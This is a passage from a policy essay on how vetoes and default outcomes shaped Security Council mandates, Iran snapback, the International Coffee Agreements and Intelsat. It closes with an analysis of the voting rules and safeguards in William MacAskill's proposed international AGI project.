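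The American abstention in 1963 was not a firm refusal. Rusk reported that agreement on the size of the enlargement had come too late for proper study, and told the committee there had been no time to consult the Senate. The committee's chairman, J. William Fulbright, called this "unusual deference" and said he had never heard of it before.

Political pressure clearly played a part in the 1963 expansion of the Security Council, but it does not always succeed. The European University Institute's *The curious case of the United Nations security council expansion of 1963* (2025) summarises Giovanni Mantilla's research in the archives of six states. He attributes the expansion to the unity and negotiating skill of the African and Asian coalition, along with procedural tactics and some luck. A second attempt to enlarge the Council, between 1979 and 1981, failed in much the same political conditions.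 That time, the reluctant great powers were the more united and skilful side.

The Charter's later history also suggests limits on what amendment can change. The Heritage Foundation's *A Narrow Path to Reforming the U.N. Security Council* (2022) counts five amendments since 1945, the last of which took effect in 1973 and enlarged the Economic and Social Council again. The permanent members have accepted changes to the size of UN bodies, but no amendment to their own privileges, such as removing a permanent seat or weakening a veto, has yet reached ratification.

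Disagreement among member states has also kept the Council from expanding. By 2022, three groups among the UN's 193 members had rival plans for a Council of 25 or 26 seats. They disagreed mainly over whether to add permanent members. No plan had enough support to pass the Assembly, so the permanent members had not needed to reject one.

The ratifications of 1965 also raised the question of who can consent for a designated party. The Soviet Union, Hungary and Czechoslovakia held that the government in Taiwan did not represent China and that its ratification had no legal force. If so, the amendments strictly lacked one of the five required consents and were not in force. The three governments did not draw that conclusion, and they pointed out that Beijing had no objection. If Beijing had objected, some members of the enlarged Council might have doubted from the start that it legally existed.

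### The end of the North Korea panel

Amendments to the Charter are rare, but the Security Council regularly decides whether to continue mandates it has created. Any of the five permanent members can abstain without blocking such a decision, but if a mandate has an end date, a vote against renewal by one of them is enough to end it.

The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 over its nuclear weapons programme. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel of eight experts that the Council added in 2009 to investigate and report on violations had a mandate that the Council had to renew every year. According to the American representative, the Council had renewed it unanimously for fourteen years. The mandate due for renewal in March 2024 ran until 30 April.

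Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the negotiations. The United States circulated its first text on 26 February, and members held three rounds of talks. The United States twice put a draft under a silence procedure, which treats a text as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline, and China and Russia objected both times. It then postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more talks, but these produced no agreement.

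China wanted the panel to produce fewer reports and the Council's sanctions committee, on which every Council member sits, to have more control over them. Russia made the much larger request that the sanctions themselves expire after a year unless the Council renewed them.

Russia used its veto over the panel to seek a yearly expiry date for the sanctions, which would have reversed the default outcome for the whole sanctions regime. Russia could not end the sanctions in 2024, because ending them required a new resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. With a yearly expiry date, Russia could have ended them by vetoing the next renewal.

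Most of the other members opposed this. The final draft offered a compromise in which the Council would be "prepared to review" the sanctions by 30 April 2025. The sanctions would have continued if the review produced no agreement, so the review would have given Russia no new power. The draft also made the panel's midterm report confidential and, at China's request, had the sanctions committee report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90.

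On 28 March thirteen members voted for the renewal, Russia voted against and China abstained. The mandate therefore lapsed on 30 April. The sanctions stayed in force, as Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press, but the UN no longer had a panel to investigate breaches of them.

Whether this was hold-up depends on what Russia wanted. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, Malta's representative said that the future of the sanctions should be separate from the panel's mandate, which would make the Russian demand a clear case of hold-up. Russia's representative replied that the sanctions were "losing relevance", that the panel had become a Western weapon, and that he saw no value in its work. On that view, it made sense to consider the sanctions and the mandate together.

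The American representative said Russia vetoed the renewal because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. Several governments accused Russia of buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". If Russia mainly wanted to end the panel, it had little reason to accept any compromise, and the demand for an expiry date gave it grounds for refusing. The public record doesn't establish Russia's motive, but the veto did end a panel that was investigating Russia. An AI inspectorate whose mandate needs renewal could face the same risk.

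The United States said it would look for another way to monitor the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. The team published its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, in May 2025, fourteen months after the veto.

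Russia cannot veto the team, because the Council does not renew it. But neither Russia nor China takes part, and the team has no UN mandate. The old panel included experts from both countries, so its findings were harder to dismiss as the work of one camp. The team has probably provided much of the information that the panel would have published, but with less authority.

### Sanctions on Iran that returned unless the Council voted

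The Council's Resolution 2231 of July 2015 dealt with Iran's nuclear programme and reversed the usual effect of a veto. It endorsed an agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The resolution ended most of the earlier UN sanctions but provided a way to bring them back, which diplomats call snapback. In the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it works as follows:

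1. A state that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council must vote within thirty days on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the old sanctions apply again after the thirtieth day.

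After a complaint, the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief, rather than whether to restore the sanctions. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could therefore complain and then veto the resolution. A permanent member that wanted to keep the relief would need eight other votes and no veto from the other four. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, giving up in advance the power to block the return of sanctions on Iran.

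The resolution also contained a time limit, which they may have obtained in exchange. If nobody completed the snapback process, all the resolution's provisions would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement was formally adopted, and the Council would close the matter. Until then, a complaint could bring the sanctions back by default, but afterwards the Council would have to vote for new ones, which Russia or China could veto.

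Only participants in the agreement could trigger snapback, so a permanent seat on the Council was not enough. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. Germany, as a participant, could make a valid complaint even without a Council seat.

### The votes of September 2025

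Britain, France and Germany started the thirty-day period on 28 August 2025 (date from Dawn, *Bid to lift UNSC nuclear sanctions on Iran fails to pass*, 2025), seven weeks before their power to do so was due to expire. They offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but no agreement followed.

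As Council president, South Korea put forward the required resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it on 19 September (Mishra 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Nine members voted against, including the United States, Britain and France. South Korea and Guyana abstained.

A week later Russia and China proposed to extend the agreement and Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. This would have kept the relief in place and given the European governments more time to use snapback. The proposal failed, and the members divided exactly as before, with four in favour, nine against and two abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions were due back at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, according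 to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (2025).

Both resolutions failed without a veto because each fell five votes short of the nine required. If Russia and China had found five more votes for either one, the United States, Britain or France could still have vetoed it.

| | North Korea panel, 2024 | Iran sanctions relief, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council voted on | Continuing the monitoring | Continuing the relief |
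| Votes for, against and abstaining | 13, 1, 2024's only abstention being China's | 4, 9, 2 |
| What happened without a decision | The monitoring ended | The sanctions returned |
| What one permanent member could do alone | End the monitoring | Prevent the relief from continuing after a complaint |

The Council used the same voting rule in both years, and the same five states had a veto, but different default outcomes led to different results. In 2024 Russia alone was able to end monitoring of North Korea that thirteen members wanted to keep. If the monitoring panel had continued until the Council voted to end it, Russia would have needed nine votes and the consent of the United States, Britain and France to close it. In 2025 sanctions on Iran returned even though Russia and China, both permanent members, opposed them. Either state could have prevented this alone if restoring the sanctions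 had required a vote.

### The dispute over whether the sanctions are back

Before the vote on 19 September, Russia's representative said there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to use snapback and called Britain, France and Germany "chronic violators", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gives the more specific objection that the three countries had skipped the agreement's own procedure for settling disputes.

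The text gives this objection some support, but not much. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure, but the agreement calls for a complaint to describe the good-faith efforts made to exhaust it. The three governments had started that procedure in January 2020, so the argument is partly about whether a process begun more than five years earlier still counted. The resolution also requires only that the complaining state believe Iran had broken its commitments, not that the Council or anyone else find that it had.

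The three governments treated the sanctions as back in force from 28 September, and the European Union restored its own measures the next day. Russia and China did not accept this, and on 18 October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's work on the matter was over.

Snapback could legally restore sanctions on Iran without Russian or Chinese consent, but it could not make either state enforce them. Sanctions depend on governments inspecting cargo, freezing assets and refusing sales. Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, say they have no duty to do so. They also cannot easily get the sanctions formally lifted. If the European reading is right, that would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

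## Commodity agreements extended by separate votes of producers and consumers

The International Coffee Agreements had end dates, which members could extend by a weighted vote. Exporters and importers voted as separate groups, and an extension needed a large majority in each. In July 1989 the members used this procedure to extend the agreement for two years, but without the export quotas that had been its main purpose.

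A double majority rule requires a majority in each of two groups, counted separately. Such rules were common in commodity agreements, which are treaties between the producers and consumers of a raw material. Forethought notes that weighted voting suited commodity organisations because their functions were narrow and each member's importance was easy to measure by its exports or imports. Drafters of an AI agreement would have no equally obvious measure.

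Governments turned to a coffee treaty because prices were unstable. A frost in Brazil in 1954 pushed the American price as high as a dollar a pound, and by 1960 another surplus was coming, according to Coggins (1993), *Rationalizing the International Coffee Agreement Virtually*. The United States, the largest importer, took a leading part in the first agreement in 1962, partly because it thought steadier coffee income would make Latin America more secure. Further agreements followed in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Each ran for five or six years, according to Foli (2015), *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*.

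### How exporters and importers voted

The last agreement with quotas, the United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1983* (1983), gave exporters 1,000 votes and importers another 1,000. Each member had up to five basic votes and could hold no more than 400 in total. The agreement divided most of the remaining votes according to how much coffee each country had traded over the previous four years. The Coffee Council, where all the members sat, recalculated the votes every October, so the weights reflected recent trade without the long negotiations needed to change IMF quotas.

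The required majority depended on the decision.

| Decision | What it needed | Votes in one group that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | A majority of the votes cast in each group | 500 |
| Export quotas | Two-thirds of the votes cast in each group | 334 |
| Extension | 58% of the members, with 70% of all votes in each group | 301 |
| Amendment | Acceptance by 75% of the countries in each group, with 85% of the exporters' votes and 80% of the importers' | 151 exporting votes or 201 importing votes |

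The first two figures in the right-hand column assume that everyone votes. (Coggins writes that quotas passed by simple majority, but Article 28 of the agreement requires two-thirds.) The extension rule counted all votes, including those of absent members. The International Coffee Council's *Extension of the International Coffee Agreement 1976* (1981) shows that the members had already used the same percentages under the 1976 agreement.

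If a member with the maximum of 400 votes opposed the rest of its group, the others had 600 votes, or 60%. That was enough for ordinary business but not for quotas or an extension, so a single member could veto the decisions that mattered most. To prevent this for extensions, the drafters would have had to set the cap at 300, which would have left the others with exactly the 70% they needed.

Brazil, the largest exporter, was probably well below the cap. It held 30.83% of the main export quotas in 1983/84. After basic votes and a few fixed votes for small producers, exporters had a little over 800 votes left to divide in proportion to trade. If Brazil's exports matched its quota share, it had about 250 votes in all. With that many votes, it could block an amendment alone, but to block an extension it needed a partner such as Colombia, or two smaller exporters such as Indonesia and El Salvador.

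On the importers' side, about 25 members had five basic votes each, which left about 875 votes to divide according to trade. A country therefore needed roughly 34% of the group's imports to block an extension alone. Coggins' demand estimates imply that North America took about 36% in 1984/85, which would have given the United States and Canada a little over 320 votes together. The United States alone probably had close to the roughly 300 votes needed to block an extension, but it is hard to say whether it was above or below that number.

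The cap also did not limit blocs. The European Community could cast its member states' votes together, and an exporter could lend its votes to another exporter even if that put the recipient over the cap.

### The repeat vote

The agreement contained an unusual device against a lone objector. Article 15 applied it to any decision that required two-thirds of the votes cast in each group:

1. If a proposal fails because three or fewer exporters, or three or fewer importers, vote against it, the Council can vote again within 48 hours.
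2. If it fails again because of two or fewer members of a group, the Council can hold a third vote within 24 hours.
3. If a single exporter or a single importer is the only obstacle on the third vote, the proposal counts as adopted.

The Council could hold each repeat vote only if a majority of the members present and a simple majority of the votes in each group supported doing so. Otherwise, the proposal failed.

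Under this procedure, a country with 400 votes could delay a decision on quotas for about three days but could not block it alone. The delay gave the other members time to offer a concession and the objector time to look for allies. To block the decision, the objector needed at least one ally to stay with it through the third vote, and a large buyer or producer could often find one. The procedure therefore protected the Council much better against an isolated state than against a small coalition.

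The wording of Article 15 does not cover extension, because extension required its own majority of 58% of members and 70% of votes. A lone member with more than 300 votes could therefore block an extension. The drafters may have seen less need for protection with extensions, because a member that disliked one did not have to join it. Under Article 68, any government that had not notified the United Nations of its acceptance by the day the extension began ceased to be a party. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, extended that treaty for everyone in 1995, including those who would have preferred a shorter term.

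### Extension as a way of changing the treaty

The Council could extend the agreement "with or without modification". A modified extension needed 70% of the votes in each group, while an amendment needed 80% or 85%, so the rules were easiest to change at the end of a term.

In September 1981 the Council had already extended the 1976 agreement by one year so that governments could consider amendments, which resulted in the 1983 agreement (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Extension of the International Coffee Agreement 1976*, 1982). Koremenos (2002), in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?*, uses coffee to argue that well-chosen terms and renegotiation clauses can keep states cooperating when their relative power shifts unpredictably. A fixed term lets members renegotiate after such a shift, but it also gives dissatisfied members a date on which they can let the arrangement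 end.

### The end of the quotas in 1989

The members could still agree on quotas less than a year before the system collapsed. In October 1988 they set a global export quota of 56 million bags to keep the price between $1.15 and $1.45 a pound, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New coffee production quotas aimed at stabilizing* (1988).

Renewing the whole agreement was harder. The United States and many European consumers wanted radical changes, while producers preferred minor ones (the Los Angeles Times' *Survival of Coffee Pact at Stake as Talks Begin*). The main dispute was over producers who sold coffee cheaply to countries outside the agreement, so that consumers in member countries were in effect paying more for the same product. The Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact* reports that Brazil and the United States were far apart on the eve of the last meeting.

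Exporters also disagreed over quota shares. Buyers increasingly wanted the milder coffees of Colombia and Central America, but Brazil resisted a cut in its own quota to make room for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grounds for a Price War*.

On 30 June 1989 a British minister told Parliament that the Council would meet three days later to consider two draft extensions that kept the economic provisions (Hansard (1989)). If neither obtained the required majority, the Council could extend the agreement without those provisions. Britain and its Community partners supported an extension in principle while members worked on a new agreement.

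The Council chose the fallback on 3 July. It extended the agreement for two years from 1 October without quotas, and suspended the existing quotas from 4 July, according to another minister's answer in Hansard (1989). It is unclear whether one member alone or several together blocked the two stronger drafts.

The resolution, printed in Tractatenblad's *Internationale Koffieovereenkomst, 1983, met bijlagen* (1989), required at least twenty exporters and ten importers to accept the extension. Those accepting in each group also had to hold a majority of that group's votes. A government whose parliament had not yet approved the extension could promise to apply it provisionally and finish its procedures by the end of March 1990. The Community and its twelve member states made this promise on 29 September 1989, one day before the deadline. If too few governments had accepted, the Council would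 have decided whether to continue the agreement among those that had or to wind up the organisation.

Brazil and the United States, which were on opposite sides of the main dispute, both accepted the extension, so they stayed in the agreement once it no longer restricted trade.

### Prices fell, and the agreement kept going

Coffee growers lost a great deal of money as prices fell by up to half. Foli reports that in 1992 prices reached their lowest level in twenty years. President Virgilio Barco of Colombia wrote to President George H.W. Bush that producers would lose $4 billion in the first year, including more than $400 million in Colombia. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush's Pitch to Ease Coffee Nerves* quotes Bush's reply that his government was "very sympathetic", but the quotas did not return.

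Meanwhile, the members kept extending the agreement. The United Nations depositary record *International Coffee Agreement, 1983* lists a further extension from October 1991, and another United Nations record lists two more, from October 1992 and October 1993. An agreement due to end in 1989 therefore lasted five years longer. It kept the organisation and its statistics but did not control exports during that time.

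Attempts to restore quotas failed. The Independent reported that one two-week negotiation ended in deadlock before delegates reached the hardest questions, which were each producer's quota and the prices to defend. In July 1993 Brazil, Colombia and the Central American producers agreed among themselves to hold back 20% of their exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Latin Americans Try to Raise Coffee Prices* (1993). They no longer needed the importers' votes, but had to enforce the limit without the importers' help.

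The United States left the organisation in 1993, returned in 2005 and left again in June 2018. The 1983 agreement had already allowed any party to leave on ninety days' notice without giving a reason. The double majority remained after the quotas ended, and the 2001 agreement still counted exporters and importers separately (Irish Treaty Series (2002)).

### The voting rule and the members' interests

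The voting rule seems to have mattered less than what the members wanted. They had agreed on quotas under a two-thirds double majority in October 1988, and the 70% they needed for an extension the following July was only slightly higher. The renewal negotiations had exposed disagreements about cheap sales and quota shares, which members could leave unsettled when they were setting quotas for a single year.

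The votes were still more than a formality. Bates and Lien (1984), in *A Note on the International Coffee Agreement*, modelled the 1982 allocation of quotas as a weighted voting game and tested the model against allocations that had passed and others that had failed. Evidently, members put competing proposals to a vote, and the distribution of votes affected which ones had a chance of passing.

Coggins blames the collapse largely on smaller exporters who were unhappy with their quotas, and also mentions importers tired of high prices. His calculations support the importers' complaint. Using data for 1984/85, he found that a free market would cut the price from $172 to about $85 a bag, which is close to the fall that followed. He also says that Canada and Australia left in 1987, but the Dutch record lists only New Zealand as withdrawing that year and shows Canada accepting the extension in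 1989.

Other commodity agreements give some support to this view. Coggins considers that those for cocoa, sugar, rubber and tin had modest success at best, although they too brought exporters and importers together. The cocoa and rubber agreements relied on buffer stocks, which buy and sell the commodity to steady its price, so members found it hard to sustain other controls besides export quotas. The tropical timber agreement, which did not try to control prices, was easier to sustain. Its council extended it by two years in May 1989, six weeks before the coffee vote, and left open an extension of two more (the International Tropical Timber Council's *Extension Of The International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1983* (1989)).

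A lower voting threshold would probably not have saved the coffee quotas for long. If a simple majority in each group had been enough and the other members had outvoted the United States, it could have declined the extension and been outside the agreement by 1 October. Exporters would then have had a strong incentive to sell it coffee outside their quotas, the practice that had divided the members. As the largest buyer, the United States had most of this leverage whether or not it held 301 votes. Brazil could have done similar damage by leaving and exporting as much as it liked.

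The default outcome may have mattered more than the exact majority. Because the agreement had an end date, members who disliked the quotas only had to withhold their votes for an extension. If the agreement had continued until members voted to end it, those members would have had to either leave or win a majority of all members and two-thirds of the votes in each group. Leaving would have been awkward for the United States because it was pressing Colombia, which depended on coffee income, to reduce its drug exports. The United States might have stayed for some years and bargained for better terms, but probably not indefinitely if coffee sold outside the agreement remained much cheaper.

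## Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for advanced AI

In 1964 the United States obtained 61% of the votes in Intelsat, a new international satellite organisation, in return for promising to renegotiate the terms later. The renegotiated agreement of 1971 limited any one member to 40%. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a similar bargain for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. His agreement would set up a joint project to build AGI, with the United States holding 52% of the equity, whereas some other proposed agreements would restrict AI.

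### A majority for Comsat

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell the history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and put the first person in space, but the United States led in communications satellites. President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success and more influence in developing countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to set up a global satellite system with other nations. Telecommunications companies and the public each held half its shares.

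The United States had the money and technology to build the satellites alone. But a global network needed ground stations abroad, and imposing it on other countries would have been bad propaganda. Gleason, testifying later for the US government, also mentioned the advantage of spreading the risk among telephone companies. American officials negotiated only with western European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia, because a small group could agree faster and would accept weighted voting more readily than the developing countries. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

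The result was an interim agreement, which the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reprints with its list of quotas. A member's quota determined both its number of votes and its share of the costs, which the agreement put at $200 million in total. Comsat, signing for the United States, had a quota of 61.0. Fifteen European states had 30.5 between them, including 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5.

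New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but the agreement limited the newcomers' combined original quotas to 17%. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6%. (Forethought gives 60.1% and 50.5%, slightly below the figures in the treaty.)

Comsat could take ordinary decisions alone, since these needed only a majority of the votes cast. For fourteen other kinds of decision, including approving budgets, large contracts and satellite launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5. At the start Comsat had 61 of the 100 votes, so these decisions needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so they could do nothing without Comsat. But Comsat needed 12.5 votes from them, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so at least one European member had to agree.

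A second rule limited how long the Europeans could hold out. The extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5 if the committee that ran the system had not agreed within sixty days on a budget item, contract or launch for the first phases, or on the choice of satellite for the first global coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so the drafters probably chose the number with them in mind. With their support, Comsat could overrule all of Europe after two months. But the three countries' combined quota fell below 8.5 as soon as newcomers joined, and Comsat then needed another partner.

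In practice the committee took most decisions unanimously, but the votes still mattered because everyone could predict what would happen if they failed to agree.

### The promise to renegotiate

The 1964 agreement had no amendment procedure. Instead, Article IX required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the parties would try to bring a new agreement into force by 1970. All parties were to have a chance to help determine general policy.

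But Article XV kept the interim agreement in force until a new one replaced it, so Comsat would keep its majority indefinitely if the talks failed. The other members had secured a date for negotiations but no end date for American control. They could leave on three months' notice, although at first they had no comparable system to join.

According to Forethought, the promise was largely a concession to Europe. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position later. American negotiators accepted this in exchange for control in the early years, and tried to make those years last as long as possible.

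They had good reasons to value early control. The telephone company AT&T had planned satellites in lower orbits, which would have needed expensive ground stations and mainly served rich countries. The American government wanted satellites in high orbits that keep pace with the Earth's rotation, partly because developing countries could use them with simpler equipment, and its plan prevailed. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

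### What American officials expected to lose

Well before the conference, US officials knew that the veto would be hard to keep. Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), a set of internal position papers, records that the United States had already suggested limiting any country to 50% of the votes and requiring a two-thirds majority for important decisions. With more than a third of the votes, the United States could still have blocked those decisions alone.

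The European governments did not want any single country, or even the two or three largest investors acting together, to have a veto. The papers concluded that permanent arrangements with an American veto were "not obtainable". Officials considered giving up the veto in exchange for a concession such as a guarantee that Comsat would keep managing the system for some years.

The officials also compared two ways the United States could lose its veto. The members could reduce the American vote, or they could leave it unchanged and add a rule that one or two members could never block a decision. The officials much preferred the second, because the United States would keep its votes to help pass decisions. They were confident that it could find two or more partners whenever it seriously wanted to block one.

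### The cap of 1971

The conference opened in February 1969 and lasted 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, described the talks in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Membership grew from 69 to 79 countries during the negotiations, and most of them wanted an organisation that the United States no longer dominated. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970 that settled many of the disputes. Delegates agreed the final text in May 1971.

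The new voting rules are in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member's votes | 61.0%, falling to no less than about 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Important decisions | 12.5 votes more than the largest member has | Two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors; or all the governors except three |
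| Could the United States decide alone? | Yes, on ordinary business | No |
| Could it block alone? | Yes | No |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then the organisation's own staff |

A member's votes depended mainly on how much it used the satellites. If its share of the votes exceeded 40%, the agreement divided the excess equally among the other governors, regardless of how much each had invested.

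The cap alone would have left the American veto in place, because with 40% of the votes the United States could still have kept the others from reaching two thirds. The second way of taking a decision removed the veto by letting all but three of the governors pass a decision regardless of their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to block a decision, on a board intended to have somewhat more than twenty. This was almost exactly what the Europeans had asked for. American officials had hoped to accept such a rule instead of a cut in their votes, but ended up accepting both.

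Amendments could likewise take effect by either of two routes. Two thirds of the members could bring one into force if they also held two thirds of the investment, or 85% of the members could do so regardless of investment. With 79 members, 85% meant 68 countries, so the United States would have needed eleven partners to block the second route. An amendment lapsed if it had not taken effect within eighteen months of its adoption, so Intelsat avoided the kind of indefinite wait that has held up the enlargement of the IAEA's Board.

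The United States did have a veto over the change from the interim agreement to the definitive one. The definitive agreement could take effect only if members with two thirds of the existing quotas accepted it, and the American quota was more than half. It also had to take effect within eighteen months. If too few members had accepted it in time, the interim agreement would have continued. After a rush of acceptances in December, the definitive agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline.

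### Why the United States gave up its majority

The American government was partly keeping a bargain it had already benefited from. By 1969 the satellites it wanted were working around the world under Comsat's management. Forethought argues that the United States had deliberately accepted less influence later in return for speed and control over the first decisions.

Comsat had more to lose because its votes were being cut. Washburn thought its managers accepted the change because they could see more countries joining. American use of the system would keep growing, but more slowly than other countries' use, so Comsat's share would fall anyway. Washburn had the impression, however, that the company's chairman during the early talks took the outcome as something of a personal defeat.

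Comsat also kept its management role under a six-year contract, much like the guarantee the 1968 papers had suggested seeking in return for the veto. After the contract ended, the organisation was to contract out technical work as far as practicable, so Comsat could compete for further business.

The other members' cooperation probably mattered more to the United States than a majority of the votes. A global telephone system is of limited use if other countries won't connect to it, and Europe was developing its own satellites. The United States had wanted members to use only the one system, but it had to accept a rule that members considering a regional system would consult Intelsat about possible economic harm. Intelsat could recommend against a new system but not forbid it. By 1985 the United States was using this freedom itself, after its regulator approved private satellite systems that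 most Intelsat members disliked.

Washburn said that year that nobody had asked to amend the agreement. But competition from other satellites and undersea cables eventually made an organisation of governments seem unsuitable. A U.S. Senate committee concluded that Intelsat should become an ordinary company, and it became one in 2001.

### MacAskill's joint project

MacAskill set out the AI version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the supply of advanced computer chips. Taiwan matters even more to that supply, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later.

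The project would pay one or more AI companies to develop AGI. Members would agree not to train AI models above a certain size outside the project without its approval. Equity would determine how profits and votes are divided.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders, together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
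| Later investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A country would be in good standing if it had neither trained large models without permission nor attacked a member. These countries would split half of the 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population. Companies and individuals could buy some of the 23%, but would get no votes.

MacAskill's draft treaty describes these arrangements as interim. Definitive arrangements would follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived.

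The United States would hold a majority of the votes, so it would decide most matters alone. MacAskill considers this necessary to get American agreement, and points out that the likely alternative is an American project in which other countries have no say. He also thinks it would make decisions faster. He wants "meaningful constraints on US power" for the most important decisions.

### Two versions of the rule for major decisions

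MacAskill gives two different rules for these major decisions. The one in his summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need the agreement of five of the other eight. It could block any decision alone, because the rest would hold at most 48% of the votes. Any four of the other founders could also block one.

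The draft treaty text requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, and it lists amendments to the treaty among them. The summary does not list amendments, so the only explicit rule for amendments does not require the founders' consent.

How much this matters depends on whether equity that carries no votes counts toward the total from which the project calculates two thirds. Private investors would hold such equity if they bought some of the 23 points on sale and countries bought the rest. MacAskill does not work out the difference, but it follows from his figures. The calculation below assumes that countries in good standing can vote with their 10%.

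| Points bought by private investors | American share if their equity counts | American share if it drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 52% | 57.8% |
| 22 | 52% | 66.7% |
| 23 | 52% | 67.5% |

If private investors' equity counts toward the total, the United States, with 52 points, can block an amendment but needs another 14.7 points to pass one. The other eight founders together have barely enough to supply them. If that equity is excluded and private investors hold 22 points, only 78 points carry votes. The American share is then 52 ÷ 78, or exactly two thirds, so the United States can amend the treaty without anyone else's consent.

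The project would sell the 23 points in stages. Before the first sale, only 77 points would belong to anyone, and the United States would hold 67.5% of them. Unless the unsold equity counted towards the total, the United States could amend the treaty alone from the first day until other countries had bought more than one point.

Countries in good standing may have no votes, because the draft describes influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and many of these countries would not be members. The result would then be more lopsided, and the United States would reach two thirds as long as private investors bought at least 12 of the 23 points.

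This is probably an oversight, because it defeats the purpose MacAskill gives for having major decisions. An amendment could remove the other members' remaining protections or postpone the renegotiation beyond 2045. The draft also leaves open whether an amendment would bind members who voted against it.

Several simple changes would fix the problem. The treaty could count all equity, including equity without votes, when working out two thirds. It could restore the requirement for the founders' consent that appears in the summary. Or it could copy the 1964 Intelsat rule more closely and require a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member. No member could meet that requirement alone, however the project counted the rest.

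The draft's list of major decisions also omits the limit on the size of models that members may train outside the project. The project can change this limit, and the United States could apparently set it alone, even though every member would have to obey it.

### Physical vetoes

Control of the computers might matter more than votes, and half the project's computing power would be in the United States. MacAskill's summary therefore includes kill switches for the data centres, which the leaders of every founding country could use. It also proposes, if technically feasible, encrypting the finished models and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

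The kill switches would in effect give even New Zealand a veto over the whole project, which it could use without a vote. MacAskill intends them as protection in case the United States seizes the data centres after AGI arrives. He doubts the United States would accept them, and suggests a milder alternative in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips. The draft treaty text includes neither the switches nor the divided models. Without them, the other founders would have to rely on the United States to respect a vote it had lost.

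### Reasons, doubts and objections

MacAskill favors a joint project mainly because it could slow AI development at the most dangerous moment. If several governments controlled the only project of its kind, they could pause for a few months without a competitor overtaking them. He also wants to prevent any one country from using AI to establish a dictatorship. He thinks a group of democracies would be safer than a single one, because each would fear the others and insist on checks.

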